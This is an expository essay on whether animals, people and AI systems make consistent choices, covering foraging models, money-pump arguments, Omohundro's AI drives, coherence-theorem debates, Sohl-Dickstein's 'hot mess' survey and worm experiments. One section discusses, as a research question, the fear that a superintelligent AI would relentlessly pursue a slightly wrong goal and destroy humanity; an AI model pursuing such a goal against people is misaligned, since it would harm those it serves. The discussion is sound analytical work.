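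Kacelnik argued that an animal that consistently maximises its fitness is economically rational by definition, because it consistently maximises something. Zilhão accepts this but considers it trivial, because experimenters watch animals choose between flowers, dishes of food or mates, not between amounts of fitness. An animal could consistently maximise its fitness and still rank three flowers in a cycle, if the benefit of visiting one flower depended on what else grew nearby.

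It is also hard to establish that an animal maximises fitness. No organism does so in all circumstances, so researchers have to identify the circumstances that mattered in the evolution of its species. In practice, they observe which strategy the animal prefers. Given suitable assumptions, almost any strategy could pass as fitness-maximising, and treating a strategy as the best because the animal prefers it would be circular.

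### A forager that chooses in a cycle

Zilhão's objection depends on a case in which maximising fitness leads to inconsistent choices. Houston, McNamara and Steer (2007) constructed one in *Violations of transitivity under fitness maximization*. Their model describes an animal trying to survive the winter. Its energy reserves range from 0, at which it starves, to 40. It uses one unit of energy in each time step, and an item of food restores two units on average. The animal can forage in three ways, which differ in how often they yield food and how much they expose it to predators.

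| Option | Chance of finding food in a step | Chance that a predator kills the animal in a step | Average change in reserves |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.55 | 0.00001 | +0.1 |
| C | 0.75 | 0.00001 | +0.5 |

Suppose only two of these options exist in any one winter. When the animal's reserves are between 15 and 38, it has the best chance of survival if it chooses B over A, C over B and A over C. Its reserves can be the same in all three cases, so a change in hunger does not explain the cycle.

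The choice of C over B is easy to understand, because C yields more food at the same risk. The other two choices depend on how quickly the animal could recover from a run of bad luck. A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose that every item of food is worth exactly two units and that reserves have no upper limit, so that each step moves them up or down by one. An animal with reserves of n that always used an option with a chance p of finding food, where p is more than a half, would eventually starve with probability

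((1 − p)/p)ⁿ.

With reserves of 15, this is about 1 in 20 for B and 1 in 14 million for C.

If the animal uses A for a single step before returning to the other option, it avoids a 1 in 100,000 chance of meeting a fatal predator but is slightly more likely to starve later. If the other option is B, the extra risk of starvation is about 1 in 1,000, so the animal should stay with B. If the other option is C, the extra risk is only about 1 in 20 million, so it should take A. Houston and colleagues explain that an option can act as insurance even when the animal doesn't choose it. The animal can forage in safety when it has C to fall back on, but it has to keep its reserves high when it has only B.

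With the same numbers, the animal also violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives. If all three options are available throughout the winter, it never needs B, because C is no more dangerous and yields more food. It therefore chooses as it would between A and C alone, taking A when its reserves are 15 or more. Adding C has made it switch from B to A. This also violates regularity, because adding an option has made the animal more likely to choose an existing one. Pete Trimmer showed in 2013 that optimal strategies can violate regularity, and can do so under a wider range of conditions when options may disappear. A violation of regularity is therefore weaker evidence against maximising than it first appears, at least when the added option changes what the animal can expect later.

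Variation in the food supply can have a similar effect. If an animal always had the same foods within reach, it would do best to take whichever gave the most energy for the time spent eating it, and ranking foods by this single number would make its choices consistent. But foods come and go, so an animal must sometimes decide whether to eat a poor food now or wait for a better one. BioEd Online's *why irrational choices can be rational* describes a model of this problem by Trimmer and colleagues. In the model, for some food values and some probabilities of foods appearing or vanishing, an animal does best by choosing food A over B, B over C, and C over A.

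### How much of Stanovich's view survives

Stanovich could accept that these models weaken the claim that fitness brings consistency, and still keep most of his view that simplicity brings it. His claim that consistency is easy for animals does not depend on natural selection favouring consistency, because a fixed strength of response to each option is enough to produce it. An animal whose responses depended only on the option and its own reserves could not produce the cycle above, because at any given level of reserves it would have one value for each option. To choose as the model requires, it must also adjust its response to A according to whether B or C is available. That is extra sensitivity to context, which Stanovich says is what makes people inconsistent.

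Whether evolution would produce the more complicated animal depends on how much the added complexity helps it. A simpler animal that always prefers the option with the most food takes C over B, B over A and C over A. In a winter with A and C, it runs an unnecessary risk of 1 in 100,000 at each step, or about 1 per cent over 1,000 steps. Natural selection can act on a difference of that size. But the simpler animal could do just as well if the species rarely met both kinds of winter, or if tracking the available options had disadvantages.

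In 2012 McNamara, Trimmer and Houston used a model to try to explain why animals value an option partly according to the condition they were in when they learned about it. In *Is state-dependent valuation more adaptive than simpler rules?*, Halpern and Seeman (2016) propose simpler strategies, based on limits to computation, that perform better in the same simulated environment. They argue that anyone who thinks natural selection favoured the more elaborate mechanism has to show that it beats the simple ones.

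But simple rules are not always consistent. In *Do we expect natural selection to produce rational behaviour?* (2007), Houston, McNamara and Steer discuss the possibility that a bad decision is a side effect of a rule that performs well overall. The hurried shopper's rule of looking only at the first and last items could serve an animal well in most places, even though it violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Stanovich's explanation therefore works only for simple agents whose rules give each option a single value.

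Models of how an ideal forager would behave do not show how often real birds choose inconsistently, or whether people do so more often. They therefore do not support Zilhão's conclusion that birds, rats and chimpanzees do no better than people as rational agents. Consistency and fitness also go together in some cases. *Mate choice in fruit flies is rational and adaptive* (Arbuthnott, Fedina and colleagues, 2017) reports that male flies ranked females from different genetic lines transitively, and that their preferences helped them produce more offspring. This is compatible with Zilhão's more careful claim that the two kinds of rationality should match only where the quantity an animal appears to maximise is a good substitute for fitness.

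### Order without preferences

In his 1962 article *Irrational Behavior and Economic Theory*, the economist Gary Becker suggested instead that orderly behaviour might come from the limits on what agents can do, so that we don't need to suppose they have preferences.

Suppose that a consumer with income m can buy apples at price p and oranges at price q. The consumer spends everything but picks a point at random along the budget line. The number of apples is then equally likely to be anything from 0 to m/p, so the average over many such consumers is

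average apples = m/(2p), and likewise average oranges = m/(2q).

If the price of apples doubles, the average purchase of apples halves. The crowd obeys the law of demand, buying less of a good when its price rises, even though nobody in it prefers one thing to another.

Average purchases of apples fall when their price rises, even if consumers receive enough extra money to make up for the increase. Suppose each consumer has 8 to spend, apples cost 1 and oranges cost 2. The average purchase is 4 apples and 2 oranges. The price of apples then rises to 2, and each consumer receives an extra 4, just enough to afford the old average bundle at the new prices. The new average is 3 apples and 3 oranges, because the budget line now contains fewer points with many apples and more points with many oranges.

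The averages also satisfy GARP, because the midpoint of any budget line maximises the number of apples times the number of oranges. It does so because two amounts of spending with a fixed sum have the largest product when they are equal. The averages can also satisfy GARP when choices are not uniform. If the crowd spends the same average fraction s of its income on apples at all prices, its average purchases of x apples and y oranges maximise xˢy¹⁻ˢ.

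The crowd does not have to be very large. In the two-budget test where apples and oranges swap prices of 1 and 2, the average of 100 random choosers could violate GARP only if it fell below 8/3 apples on the first budget and below 8/3 oranges on the second. We would expect 4 in each case, and the standard deviation of the average is about 0.23, so each shortfall would be almost six standard deviations. An experimenter who pooled the choices of 100 insects choosing at random would almost certainly report perfect consistency.

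Becker wanted to show that economists could keep their main conclusions about markets even if psychologists were right about individuals. He was not arguing that people choose at random. He also considered inert consumers, who keep buying what they bought before. When prices change, those who can no longer afford their old purchases have to change what they buy, which also pushes average demand away from goods that have become more expensive.

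In 1993, Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder extended the idea to trading by simulating markets in which computer programs made random offers to buy and sell. One group of programs could not trade at a loss, so buyers never bid more than a unit was worth to them and sellers never asked for less than it cost them. Markets with these programs achieved close to the maximum possible gains from trade, much like markets with human traders, while markets without the restriction did worse.

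A small market shows how the restriction helps. Two buyers value a unit at 10 and 6, and two sellers have costs of 2 and 7. The largest possible gain is 8, from a trade between the buyer at 10 and the seller at 2. After that trade, the other two can't trade without a loss. If trading continues until no profitable trade remains, the only other possible outcome is that the buyer at 10 trades with the seller at 7 and the buyer at 6 trades with the seller at 2, for a total gain of 7. The traders therefore achieve at least 87.5 per cent of the possible gains, however foolish their offers. Random bidding also helps, because a buyer who can bid anything up to 10 will tend to outbid one who can bid no more than 6.

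In *Rational Choice and Social Theory* (1994), the philosopher Debra Satz and the political scientist John Ferejohn argued that rational-choice theory explains behaviour best where competition or scarcity leaves agents little room to choose. In their view, economists have had more success with firms than with consumers because a firm that doesn't seek profits in a competitive market will fail, whereas consumers can survive while buying all sorts of things. The theory also works better for political parties in competitive elections than for individual voters. Competition explains much of what these firms and parties do, so the theorist needs to know little about their psychology.

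Applied to insects, this argument offers an alternative to Stanovich's explanation. An insect with barely enough energy to last until evening may have only one course of action that keeps it alive. Insects that do anything else die, so the survivors look like maximisers. On this account, insects appear consistent because their lives are harsh, not because their minds are simple. A well-fed insect should then look less consistent, and a person trading in a competitive market should look more consistent than the same person choosing a holiday.

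Constraints do not explain every kind of consistent behaviour. Becker's result concerns averages, and a well-chosen set of budgets will show that most individual random choosers are inconsistent. Random choosers' average purchase of apples, m/(2p), also does not depend on the price of oranges. If a group buys more apples when oranges become more expensive, and income and the price of apples stay the same, uniform random choice does not explain its behaviour. Gode and Sunder's result is also limited, because Dave Cliff and Janet Bruten showed in 1997 that prices among random traders can settle well away from the competitive price, depending on the shapes of supply and demand.

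The argument from scarcity is weakest in the laboratory. When an experimenter puts two dishes of food within equal reach of an animal, scarcity does not force it towards either. An animal without preferences would go to each about half the time. If the animal reliably takes the same dish wherever the experimenter puts it, the explanation has to include something about the animal. The argument is more persuasive as a warning about observations in the wild and experiments that report only a group average.

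### Redescribing the options

The cycle in the foraging model disappears if we describe the options differently. The animal takes B over A, C over B and A over C. But A with B as a fallback is not the same prospect as A with C as a fallback. If we count the fallback as part of each option, there are six options:

| Menu | Chosen option | Rejected option |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | B with A as fallback | A with B as fallback |
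| B and C | C with B as fallback | B with C as fallback |
| A and C | A with C as fallback | C with A as fallback |

No option appears in more than one menu, so no two choices can conflict, and a utility function can represent all three.

According to BioEd Online, the economist Herbert Gintis thought the violations in the model of vanishing foods were only apparent, because the animal really had more than three options. *The non-Independence of superficially-Irrelevant Alternatives*, a forum post about the same model, similarly argues that someone who prefers A to B when they expect more B later may not prefer A to B in all circumstances, so researchers who leave out the expectation oversimplify the choice.

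This is a reasonable account of what the forager is doing, but the table would fit any other behaviour equally well. Two of the eight possible patterns of choice are cycles under the original descriptions, but all eight fit a ranking under the new ones, so we learn nothing about how the animal behaves by calling it consistent in this sense. Zilhão makes this criticism of biologists who restore consistency by changing the utility function or the description of the problem. Each change may be plausible, but if they make one whenever they find a violation, the claim that animals are consistent becomes trivial. He adds that theorists have the same difficulty with people, which he takes as another reason to doubt that animals are special.

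A redescription is informative about behaviour if researchers fix it in advance and it predicts choices they have not yet observed. The idea that an option's value includes its fallback passes this test, because it implies that the cycle should vanish when the animal cannot use today's menu to predict its future options. Suppose the animal has reserves of 20 and has learned that it will have A and B for the rest of the winter, whatever is on offer today. Its best choices today are C over B, B over A and C over A. If it has learned that it will have A and C, its best choices are A over C, C over B and A over B. The two rankings differ, but both are transitive. If an animal kept choosing in a cycle after this training, fallbacks would not explain its behaviour, and researchers would have to test any further distinction they proposed.

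Hunger can enter the description in the same way. In *State-Dependent Decisions Cause Apparent Violations of Rationality in Animal Choice* (2004), Schuck-Paim, Pompilio and Kacelnik studied starlings whose hunger alters their choices, and treated an option's value as depending on both the option and the chooser's state. An experimenter can control how much a bird has eaten before it chooses and predict how its preferences will change. Explanations of human choices can be tested in the same way. If politeness explains why Sen's dinner guest leaves the last apple, the guest should take the last apple when alone at home.

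This gives Stanovich a partial answer to Zilhão. Researchers may need to redescribe the options of animals as well as people, but they can compare how many distinctions each requires. If two measurements, such as hunger and expected food supply, predict nearly all of an insect's choices, while a person's choices keep requiring new distinctions, the consistency model fits the insect better in a nontrivial sense. The comparison is fair only if researchers allow the same number of adjustments for both.

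### Whether the axioms are at fault

When a well-adapted animal violates an axiom, we can also question the axiom. Stanovich and Richard West found that people who scored higher on intelligence tests more often gave the answers that standard rules of reasoning recommend, and argued that this supported the rules. The commentary *Do the birds and bees need cognitive reform?* (2001) rejects that argument, maintaining that if creatures with modest minds break the rules in their natural environments, this is more of a problem for the rules than for the creatures. Trimmer likewise concludes that optimal violations of regularity undermine utility theory. *Factors Modulating the Occurrence of the Selective-Value Effect in Tufted Capuchin Monkeys*, a 2025 study of decision biases, warns that economic axioms can be a misleading standard for animal choices because natural selection does not work by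 principles of coherence.

The foraging model supports part of this criticism. Making the animal rank A, B and C the same way every winter would reduce its chance of survival. Transitivity is therefore a bad guide to choosing between foods if it is applied without considering what the animal expects to find later.

The model is a weaker argument against transitivity in general, because the animal maximises a single quantity, its chance of surviving the winter, and ranks complete strategies for the winter transitively by that quantity. A trader could not easily exploit the animal as a money pump, because the trader would have to keep changing which options were available, and an animal that came to expect those changes would no longer have the preferences that formed the cycle.

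Fitness is also a doubtful standard for people. Someone who uses contraception may leave fewer descendants and still be doing what they want. An inconsistent habit that helped our ancestors reproduce might prevent people today from getting what they want, and they would have no reason to keep it just because it was once adaptive.

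## Opposed expectations about more capable artificial agents

Unlike natural selection, engineers can aim for consistent choice. In *Economic reasoning and artificial intelligence*, Parkes and Wellman (2015) describe AI research as an attempt to build *machina economicus*, a synthetic version of *homo economicus*, the perfectly rational agent of economic theory. If researchers succeed, or come close, machines may fit economists' assumptions about rationality better than people do. Economic theories for designing rules and incentives might then work better for machines than for the people they were meant for.

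David Parkes said in an interview with Harvard's engineering school that AI researchers frame a problem by asking what the objectives are, what to optimise and what they know about the world. That describes a machine whose designers write down its goal. Developers now build many machines in other ways, and the reasons to expect consistent choices from a machine depend on how it was built.

### Three kinds of artificial agent

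Some programs contain a written utility function. They calculate one fixed value for each option and choose the option with the highest value, a method proven to produce consistent choices. The main obstacle is the amount of calculation. A program deciding which of 30 parcels to load into a van has more than a billion combinations to compare. If it has time for only a million and picks the best of those, its choice can depend on the order in which it examines them, even though its utility function is consistent. The hurried shopper who looks at only part of the catalogue has the same problem.

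Other programs use reinforcement learning, in which they try actions, receive numerical rewards, and adjust themselves to earn more. The result is a policy, a rule that assigns an action to each situation. A policy that earned the highest possible expected reward in every situation would be consistent, with total reward as its utility. But Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, warns that training is sensitive to its settings and starting point, and can settle on an inferior policy without any sign of this. General guarantees of success exist only for problems small enough for the program to keep a separate entry for every situation and action.

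An inferior policy can still be consistent. A robot that has wrongly learned to value coal above gold will choose coal over gold every time. Inconsistency is more likely in situations that training did not cover. For example, a robot might earn 3 for collecting A, 2 for B and 1 for C, but during training choose only between A and B or between B and C. If it has learned a value for each item, it will take A over C when first offered both. If it has learned a separate response to each pair, its training does not determine the new choice, and taking C would create a cycle in which it chooses A over B, B over C and C over A.

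Developers first train language models, the systems behind chatbots, to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection, then adjust them using feedback on their answers. This feedback could make a model's choices consistent if it rewarded the same judgements regardless of how the question is worded. But the machine-learning researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein points out that predicting text is unlike almost everything people later use the models for, so it is unclear whether their behaviour in those uses optimises anything.

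The feedback may be inconsistent. If three raters rank three answers in the orders XYZ, YZX and ZXY, most of them prefer X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. The majority choices of a single agent with shifting rankings can form the same kind of cycle. A developer can remove the cycle by giving each answer a single score, but no set of scores will agree with all three majorities. Experiments are needed to find out whether models trained in this way have consistent preferences.

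### The argument that capability brings consistency

The best-known argument for expecting more capable machines to be more consistent comes from Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). He argued that self-improving systems of any design will be driven to clarify their goals and represent them as utility functions. By a drive he meant a tendency that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts it. He gave his reason in a talk, published as text in Self-Aware Systems' *AGI-08 Talk The Basic AI Drives* (2009). An agent that does not act as if maximising expected utility can be exploited, losing resources with no compensating benefit by its own standards. A capable system that can notice such losses and change itself has a reason to stop them.

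*Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (Yudkowsky, 2017) gives a version of the argument that needs no exploiter. A hospital administrator wants only to save as many lives as possible from a fixed budget. A liver transplant would save one life for $1,000,000, and a dialysis machine would save three for $100,000. An administrator who paid for the transplant and refused the machine could have saved two more lives for $900,000 less by doing the reverse. To avoid such mistakes, the administrator has to act as if there were a consistent price for a life, though options too large for the remaining budget complicate this. The administrator doesn't need to have a price in mind, because it follows from spending the money well.

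The same reasoning applies to preferences that form a cycle. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay 1 unit of money to swap any item for one it prefers. It starts with A and 10 units. A trader who has the other two items can then make three offers:

| Offer | Item the agent gives up | Item the agent receives | Money left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | A | 10 |
| 1 | A | C | 9 |
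| 2 | C | B | 8 |
| 3 | B | A | 7 |

The agent now holds the item it started with and has 3 units less. This is the money pump that Ross gives as a reason for requiring consistency. It depends on several assumptions:

- The agent will pay a whole unit for each swap. If it would pay only a hundredth of a unit, the trader would need 300 swaps to take 3 units.
- The agent's preferences stay the same, and it cares only about which item it has and how much money. If it wanted A in the morning, C at noon, B in the afternoon and A again in the evening, it got what it paid for.
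- Someone has the items and wants to make the offers, or circumstances have the same effect. Yudkowsky repeats Omohundro's example of a person who prefers Berkeley to San Francisco, San Jose to Berkeley and San Francisco to San Jose, and who will waste a lot of time on taxi rides without meeting a trader.
- The agent judges each offer separately, ignoring both the offers still to come and the items it has already given up.

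An agent that looks ahead can escape this pump. Suppose it knows all three offers and knows that trading stops as soon as it refuses one. If it accepted the second offer, it would also accept the third and end up with A and 7 units. Refusing the second offer would leave it with C and 9 units, which it prefers. It therefore accepts the first offer and refuses the second. It has paid 1 unit for an item it prefers to A, so it has wasted nothing.

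In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) describes a different pump that works because the agent looks ahead. The agent again starts with A, and the trader again makes up to three offers, but now trading stops as soon as the agent accepts one. The first offer is to keep A for 1 unit, the second is to swap A for B for free, and the third is to swap A for C for free. If the agent refused all three, it would keep A for nothing.

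The agent works backwards from the last offer, which it would accept because it prefers C to A. The second offer is therefore a choice between B and C, and it would take B. That makes the first offer a choice between B and paying 1 unit to keep A, which the agent already has. It prefers A to B by enough that it pays.

This pump still works only if the agent bases each choice solely on the outcomes that remain possible. An agent that could decide at the start to refuse every offer, and then stick to that decision, would keep both A and its money. Gustafsson considers and rejects this escape, but a programmer could build a machine that follows such a plan whether or not the plan is rational.

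### Avoiding losses without complete preferences

Even if capable agents avoid cycles, they might not maximise expected utility. Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, found that none of the theorems cited by writers on AI risk states the claim it was cited for. The claim was that an agent that does not maximise expected utility is liable to choose a strategy that is worse by its own standards. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem derives expected-utility maximisation from completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity, but it does not concern losses. Dutch book arguments concern guaranteed losses, but they restrict an agent's degrees of belief, not its preferences. The complete class theorem concerns inferior strategies, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences.

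Thornley focuses on completeness. An agent that does not prefer either of two options may be indifferent between them or unable to rank them, which he calls a preferential gap. Slightly improving one option distinguishes the two cases. Someone indifferent between two pots of ten dollars will prefer either pot if it gains a dollar, but someone who cannot choose between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may still be unable to choose if the egg comes with a dollar. An agent with a preferential gap has incomplete preferences, so no utility function can represent them.

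Such an agent could lose money in two steps. It starts with the egg and swaps it for the album, because it does not prefer the egg. It then pays a dollar to swap the album back for the egg, because it does not prefer the album to the egg less a dollar. But its preferences did not require either swap, and it can protect itself by never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down. Once it has given up the egg, this rule makes it refuse the egg less a dollar. Thornley shows that the rule protects an agent from every money pump that relies on incomplete preferences. The rule also never requires the agent to act against a preference, as long as its strict preferences are transitive, it knows what offers are coming, and it can predict its own later choices.

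This matters for consistency models because the rule makes choices depend on history. An agent choosing between the album and the egg less a dollar for the first time might take either, but once it has turned down the egg, it will reliably keep the album. An experimenter who ignored this history and compared only choices from the same menu would see them vary, and might blame noise or unstable preferences, even though the agent had avoided every loss.

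A critic replied to Thornley with a theorem. Suppose an agent has a price for every switch from one state of the world to another, and no series of switches that returns it to its starting point can take money from it. If it would pay to move from state 1 to state 2 and from state 2 to state 3, it will not move from state 3 back to state 1 for free, because the three moves together would cost it money. Thornley accepted the theorem but pointed out that it excludes only cycles. The critic had also said that giving the agent a price for every switch assumes completeness. By the end, they largely agreed on the mathematics and disagreed mainly about whether earlier writers had made a serious error or had just left out an assumption. A later post, *Let's look for coherence theorems*, states the disputed claim more precisely and sets out to prove that it is false in general.

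Gustafsson thinks there are compelling money-pump arguments for completeness, transitivity and independence, and something close to one for continuity. Thornley replies that Gustafsson's arguments for the other three axioms assume completeness, so they do not apply to an agent with preferential gaps.

### Whether consistency is worth what it costs

The philosopher Adam Bales criticises the argument on other grounds in *Will AI avoid exploitation?* (listed by PhilPeople as *Philosophical Studies*, 2025). He suspects that a money pump for completeness does work when the aim is to predict behaviour, so he does not rely on Thornley's objection. Instead, he considers the continuity axiom unsupported. An agent that violates it might pay a penny to avoid a disaster, however small the risk. That may be unwise, but the agent gets a lower risk of disaster in return, so it does not suffer a guaranteed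 loss.

His more important objection is that a capable machine might benefit more from other improvements than from becoming perfectly consistent. A money pump costs nothing unless someone finds and uses it. Most real exploitation works in other ways, such as lying to the victim or knowing more about the stock market, and consistent preferences do not protect against these. A developer who worked for a year on removing cycles from a trading program might have gained more by improving its forecasts. Company boards often decide by majority vote, which can produce cycles like that of the three raters, yet they survive in competitive markets.

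Bales also doubts that an inconsistent machine would always prefer a consistent successor. Suppose it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and can build a successor that prefers A to B, B to C and A to C. The successor would pay to get A instead of C, but the original machine prefers C to A, so it would expect the successor to pay for something it considers worse. This is a problem for Omohundro's claim that self-improving systems will clarify their goals, because a system can remove a cycle only by giving up one of the preferences in it.

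Computation is a further obstacle, and Yudkowsky himself says that perfect consistency usually requires too much of it in complicated problems. He adds that we might not notice the failures that remain. If a machine is much better than we are at finding inconsistencies, it may look consistent to us even when it is not. Apparent consistency is enough for predicting what a very capable machine will do, but it is no reason to expect the machines that come before it to become steadily more consistent.

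Bales still accepts a weaker claim, that pressure to avoid losses will push capable machines towards behaving like maximisers of expected utility, most strongly in situations they meet often and where others could exploit them. A program that trades all day with skilled opponents should lose any cycles in its preferences among the things it trades. The argument gives much less reason to expect the same program to be consistent about questions it rarely faces.

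### Sohl-Dickstein's hypothesis

In 2023 Sohl-Dickstein proposed the opposite relationship, which he called the hot mess theory of intelligence: "the more intelligent an agent is, the less coherent ...". He counted behaviour as coherent if it fits the pursuit of a single, well-defined goal. He was responding to the fear that a superintelligent machine would pursue a slightly wrong goal so relentlessly that it destroyed humanity. He argued that this fear assumes a very intelligent machine will also be far more coherent than any person or institution.

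His reasons resemble Stanovich's. People seem to be the most intelligent creatures on Earth, but they pursue conflicting goals and often sabotage their own plans. Acting only to maximise one utility function is a severe restriction, and he expects it to become harder to satisfy as a system becomes more complex. He says that language models misbehave by doing something ill-conceived that depends on small details of the wording or on a random number, and almost never by pursuing a clear goal of their own.

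He also denies that training a machine to optimise something makes it coherent. In reinforcement learning, programs usually have no fixed objective to optimise, because they learn from data that earlier versions of their policy produced, and often from other models that are changing at the same time. If he is right, the errors of very intelligent machines should mostly vary unpredictably between attempts instead of consistently favouring a wrong goal. Researchers tested this prediction on language models in 2026.

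In 2023 he tested the hypothesis by surveying 14 acquaintances who had, or were studying for, doctorates and had done research in neuroscience, machine learning or both. Four of them listed a total of 60 machine-learning models, non-human organisms, well-known people and human institutions. Five people then ranked all 60 by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. One of the five had also drawn up the list of organisms.

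Sohl-Dickstein asked each rater about either intelligence or coherence, not both. He asked those rating intelligence to consider each entity's capability and ignore how effectively the entity used it. He asked those rating coherence to consider how well a single fixed utility function could explain the entity's behaviour, how well the behaviour matched a self-consistent set of goals, and how far the entity was from being "a hot mess of self-undermining behavior". He did not tell the raters his hypothesis, gave each of them the entries in a random order, and then averaged the ranks.

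Within each group (living creatures, organisations and machine-learning models), the entries that some raters judged more intelligent were, on average, judged less coherent by other raters. Raters judged machine-learning models far less coherent than living creatures of the same estimated intelligence. Sohl-Dickstein suggested that natural selection might explain this difference, if greater intelligence survives only in animals that use it to increase their fitness, though he noted that evolution does not necessarily select for coherence. Comparisons between groups are especially doubtful, since at least one rater placed every organisation above every individual person because organisations consist of people.

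### How much the survey can show

Sohl-Dickstein described the survey as a pilot study with suggestive, not definitive, results, because it collected the subjective judgements of a few people with similar backgrounds. The most serious problem was that the raters disagreed widely about coherence, although they largely agreed about intelligence. He reported that the relationship between the two was larger than the statistical error in the average ranks. But he acknowledged that the raters may have interpreted the instructions differently, and averaging does not help if they were answering different questions.

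He also suggested that the result could arise even if intelligent creatures were perfectly coherent, because raters could mistake their own ignorance for incoherence. We understand more of what a sea anemone does than of what a crow does, and a crow's well-chosen action may look pointless to someone who does not know its reason.

Critics argued that the raters had treated simple behaviour as coherent behaviour. A person who heats a room all night with the window open seems to be undermining themselves, but a thermostat that wastes the same amount of fuel does not, because it cannot close the window. More capable agents have more options, so an observer can see more ways in which they could have done better. The digger wasp in Wooldridge's story raises the same problem, since raters who looked for predictability would put it near the top for coherence and those who looked for the successful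 pursuit of a goal would put it near the bottom.

The choice of organisations may also have created a negative relationship between capability and coordination that does not exist among organisations in general. Suppose half of capable organisations and half of limited ones are well coordinated, so that the two traits are unrelated. If organisations that are both limited and badly coordinated never become known, every limited organisation on a list drawn up from memory will be well coordinated, but only about half of the capable ones will be. This objection is weaker for the organisms, since people know of plenty of animals that are neither clever nor well organised.

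Some critics accepted the relationship but denied that it made powerful machines safe. Sohl-Dickstein had partly anticipated them by suggesting that an agent's effective capability is roughly its total capability multiplied by the fraction that it applies coherently. By that formula, an agent that coherently applies half of a capability of 100 has an effective capability of 50, which is still more than that of an agent that coherently applies all of a capability of 20. Critics added that developers and customers select for effective capability, so the least coherent machines will tend to lose out to others of equal intelligence. Some also objected that their own worries about AI had never assumed more coherence than people have.

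The survey is therefore better evidence about how researchers use the word "coherent" than about how machines behave. Sohl-Dickstein proposed replacing the rankings with measurements. Experimenters could test whether a machine-learning model's performance changes when they slightly alter the task or the random numbers used in training. They could also estimate how much of a scarce resource, such as food or time, an organism uses for activities with no direct link to survival or reproduction, although they would have to decide whether play and courtship count.

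Neither measurement tests the kind of consistency at issue in the money pump argument. The measure for organisms is closer to biological rationality in Kacelnik's sense. A person who spent every spare hour on music could score badly on it while satisfying every axiom of choice. A machine-learning model could score perfectly for stability by giving the same answers each time experimenters retrained it, but those answers could still rank A above B, B above C and C above A.

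## Whether animals choose consistently

Sohl-Dickstein's raters judged animals they had not tested. Researchers have offered menus and prices to real animals since the 1970s, and their results bear on the claim that simple creatures fit consistency models best. The most direct test of that claim used the nematode worm *C. elegans*.

### A budget test for worms

Katzen and colleagues clamped each worm by the middle on a small chip, at the border between two streams of liquid. One stream carried a bacterium on which worms grow quickly, and the other carried one on which they grow a little more slowly. The worm's head stayed free and swung between the streams. A worm swallows by contracting its throat. Electrodes in the chip detected each contraction, so the researchers could count the contractions in each stream over 12 minutes.

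The researchers treated these contractions as money. Each contraction takes in roughly the same volume of liquid, so it yields twice as many bacteria from a stream that is twice as dense. They defined the price of a food as one divided by its density. They did not need to impose a budget, because a worm that swallows in one stream gives up the chance to swallow in the other. Since some worms swallowed much more often than others, they measured spending as a share of each worm's total contractions.

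Seven combinations of densities gave seven budget lines. The researchers tested 203 worms, of which 104 had spent the previous day on a plate with both foods and 99 had not. Between 6 and 28 worms from each group faced each budget. Neither group's average purchases violated GARP. To check whether sampling error had hidden a violation, the researchers simulated 100 million sets of averages from the measured averages and their errors, and found no violations.

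This is weak evidence of consistency, because each worm faced only one budget and random choices pass on these seven budgets with probability 0.87. The researchers therefore used the stricter set of 11 budgets, where that probability is 0.06. Because no worm faced those budgets, they fitted a smooth curve to the seven averages, used it to predict what worms would eat on each of the 11, and added random variation. The predicted choices passed at least 98 per cent of the time.

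The figure of 0.06 also overstates how hard the stricter test is for this kind of data. It applies to a single random chooser, but the worm results are group averages, and the averages for groups of worms choosing at random would pass far more often.

The worms' response to price is more informative. Price accounted for about 58 per cent of the variation that remained after allowing for training (effect size 0.576). When the better food was dilute enough, the worms did most of their swallowing in the other stream. When the price of only one food rose, they ate more of the other in five of six comparisons. Becker's random choosers would not do that, so the worms were responding to what was on offer.

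The price response also explains why their averages passed. When two budget lines cross and the better food is relatively cheaper under the second budget, a contraction buys more of the better food and less of the poorer food under the second budget than under the first. If the worms also give the better food at least as large a share of their contractions when it is cheaper, they must eat more of it under the second budget. To violate GARP, they would have to eat more of the better food under the first budget than at the point where the lines cross, and less than that under the second. Katzen and colleagues conclude that any animal whose spending share never falls as a food becomes relatively cheaper will satisfy GARP when there are two foods.

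The worms swallowed at nearly the same rate in both streams, and their choices depended on how long they kept their heads in each. A worm that spends a larger share of its time in a stream as that stream becomes relatively denser will pass the consistency test without comparing budgets or remembering earlier ones. This supports the argument that consistent choice can require only a very simple mechanism. But a worm that divided its contractions equally at all densities would also pass, because the share it gave a stream would never fall as that stream became denser. Only the price response distinguishes the real worms from such a worm.

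It is also unclear what the worms were maximising. Katzen and colleagues ruled out total food, the amount of the better food, and growth. A worm maximising any of these would have stayed in one stream, except perhaps when the two were equally dense, but the worms ate from both. They may benefit from variety, or they may be checking whether the other stream has improved. Another possibility is that a worm cannot stop its head in the middle of a swing, in which case the fitted utility function partly describes how the worm's head moves.

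### Cycles between pairs

Testing transitivity requires at least three options, which researchers usually offer two at a time. Animals rarely make the same choice every time, so researchers use two versions of the condition that are based on how often an animal makes each choice. Suppose an animal chooses A over B and B over C more than half the time. Weak stochastic transitivity requires it to choose A over C at least half the time. Strong stochastic transitivity requires it to choose A over C at least as often as it makes either of the other two choices. An animal that chooses A over B and B over C 70 per cent of the time each, but A over C 60 per cent of the time, violates the strong version but not the weak one.

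The same species of worm violates even the weak version when choosing between some smells. *Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects within single sensory neurons* (Iwanir, Ruach and colleagues, 2019) reports that worms preferred trimethylthiazole to isoamyl alcohol, isoamyl alcohol to diacetyl, and diacetyl to trimethylthiazole. Pooling worms with different rankings did not produce this cycle, according to the paper.

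The paper's title names interactions within single sensory neurons as the cause, and a made-up example shows how these could produce a cycle. Suppose that when the worm meets each smell separately, its response has a strength of 5 for trimethylthiazole, 6 for isoamyl alcohol and 4 for diacetyl. Suppose also that trimethylthiazole halves the response to isoamyl alcohol, and diacetyl halves the response to trimethylthiazole.

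| Pair | Strength of each response | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| Trimethylthiazole and isoamyl alcohol | 5 and 3 | Trimethylthiazole |
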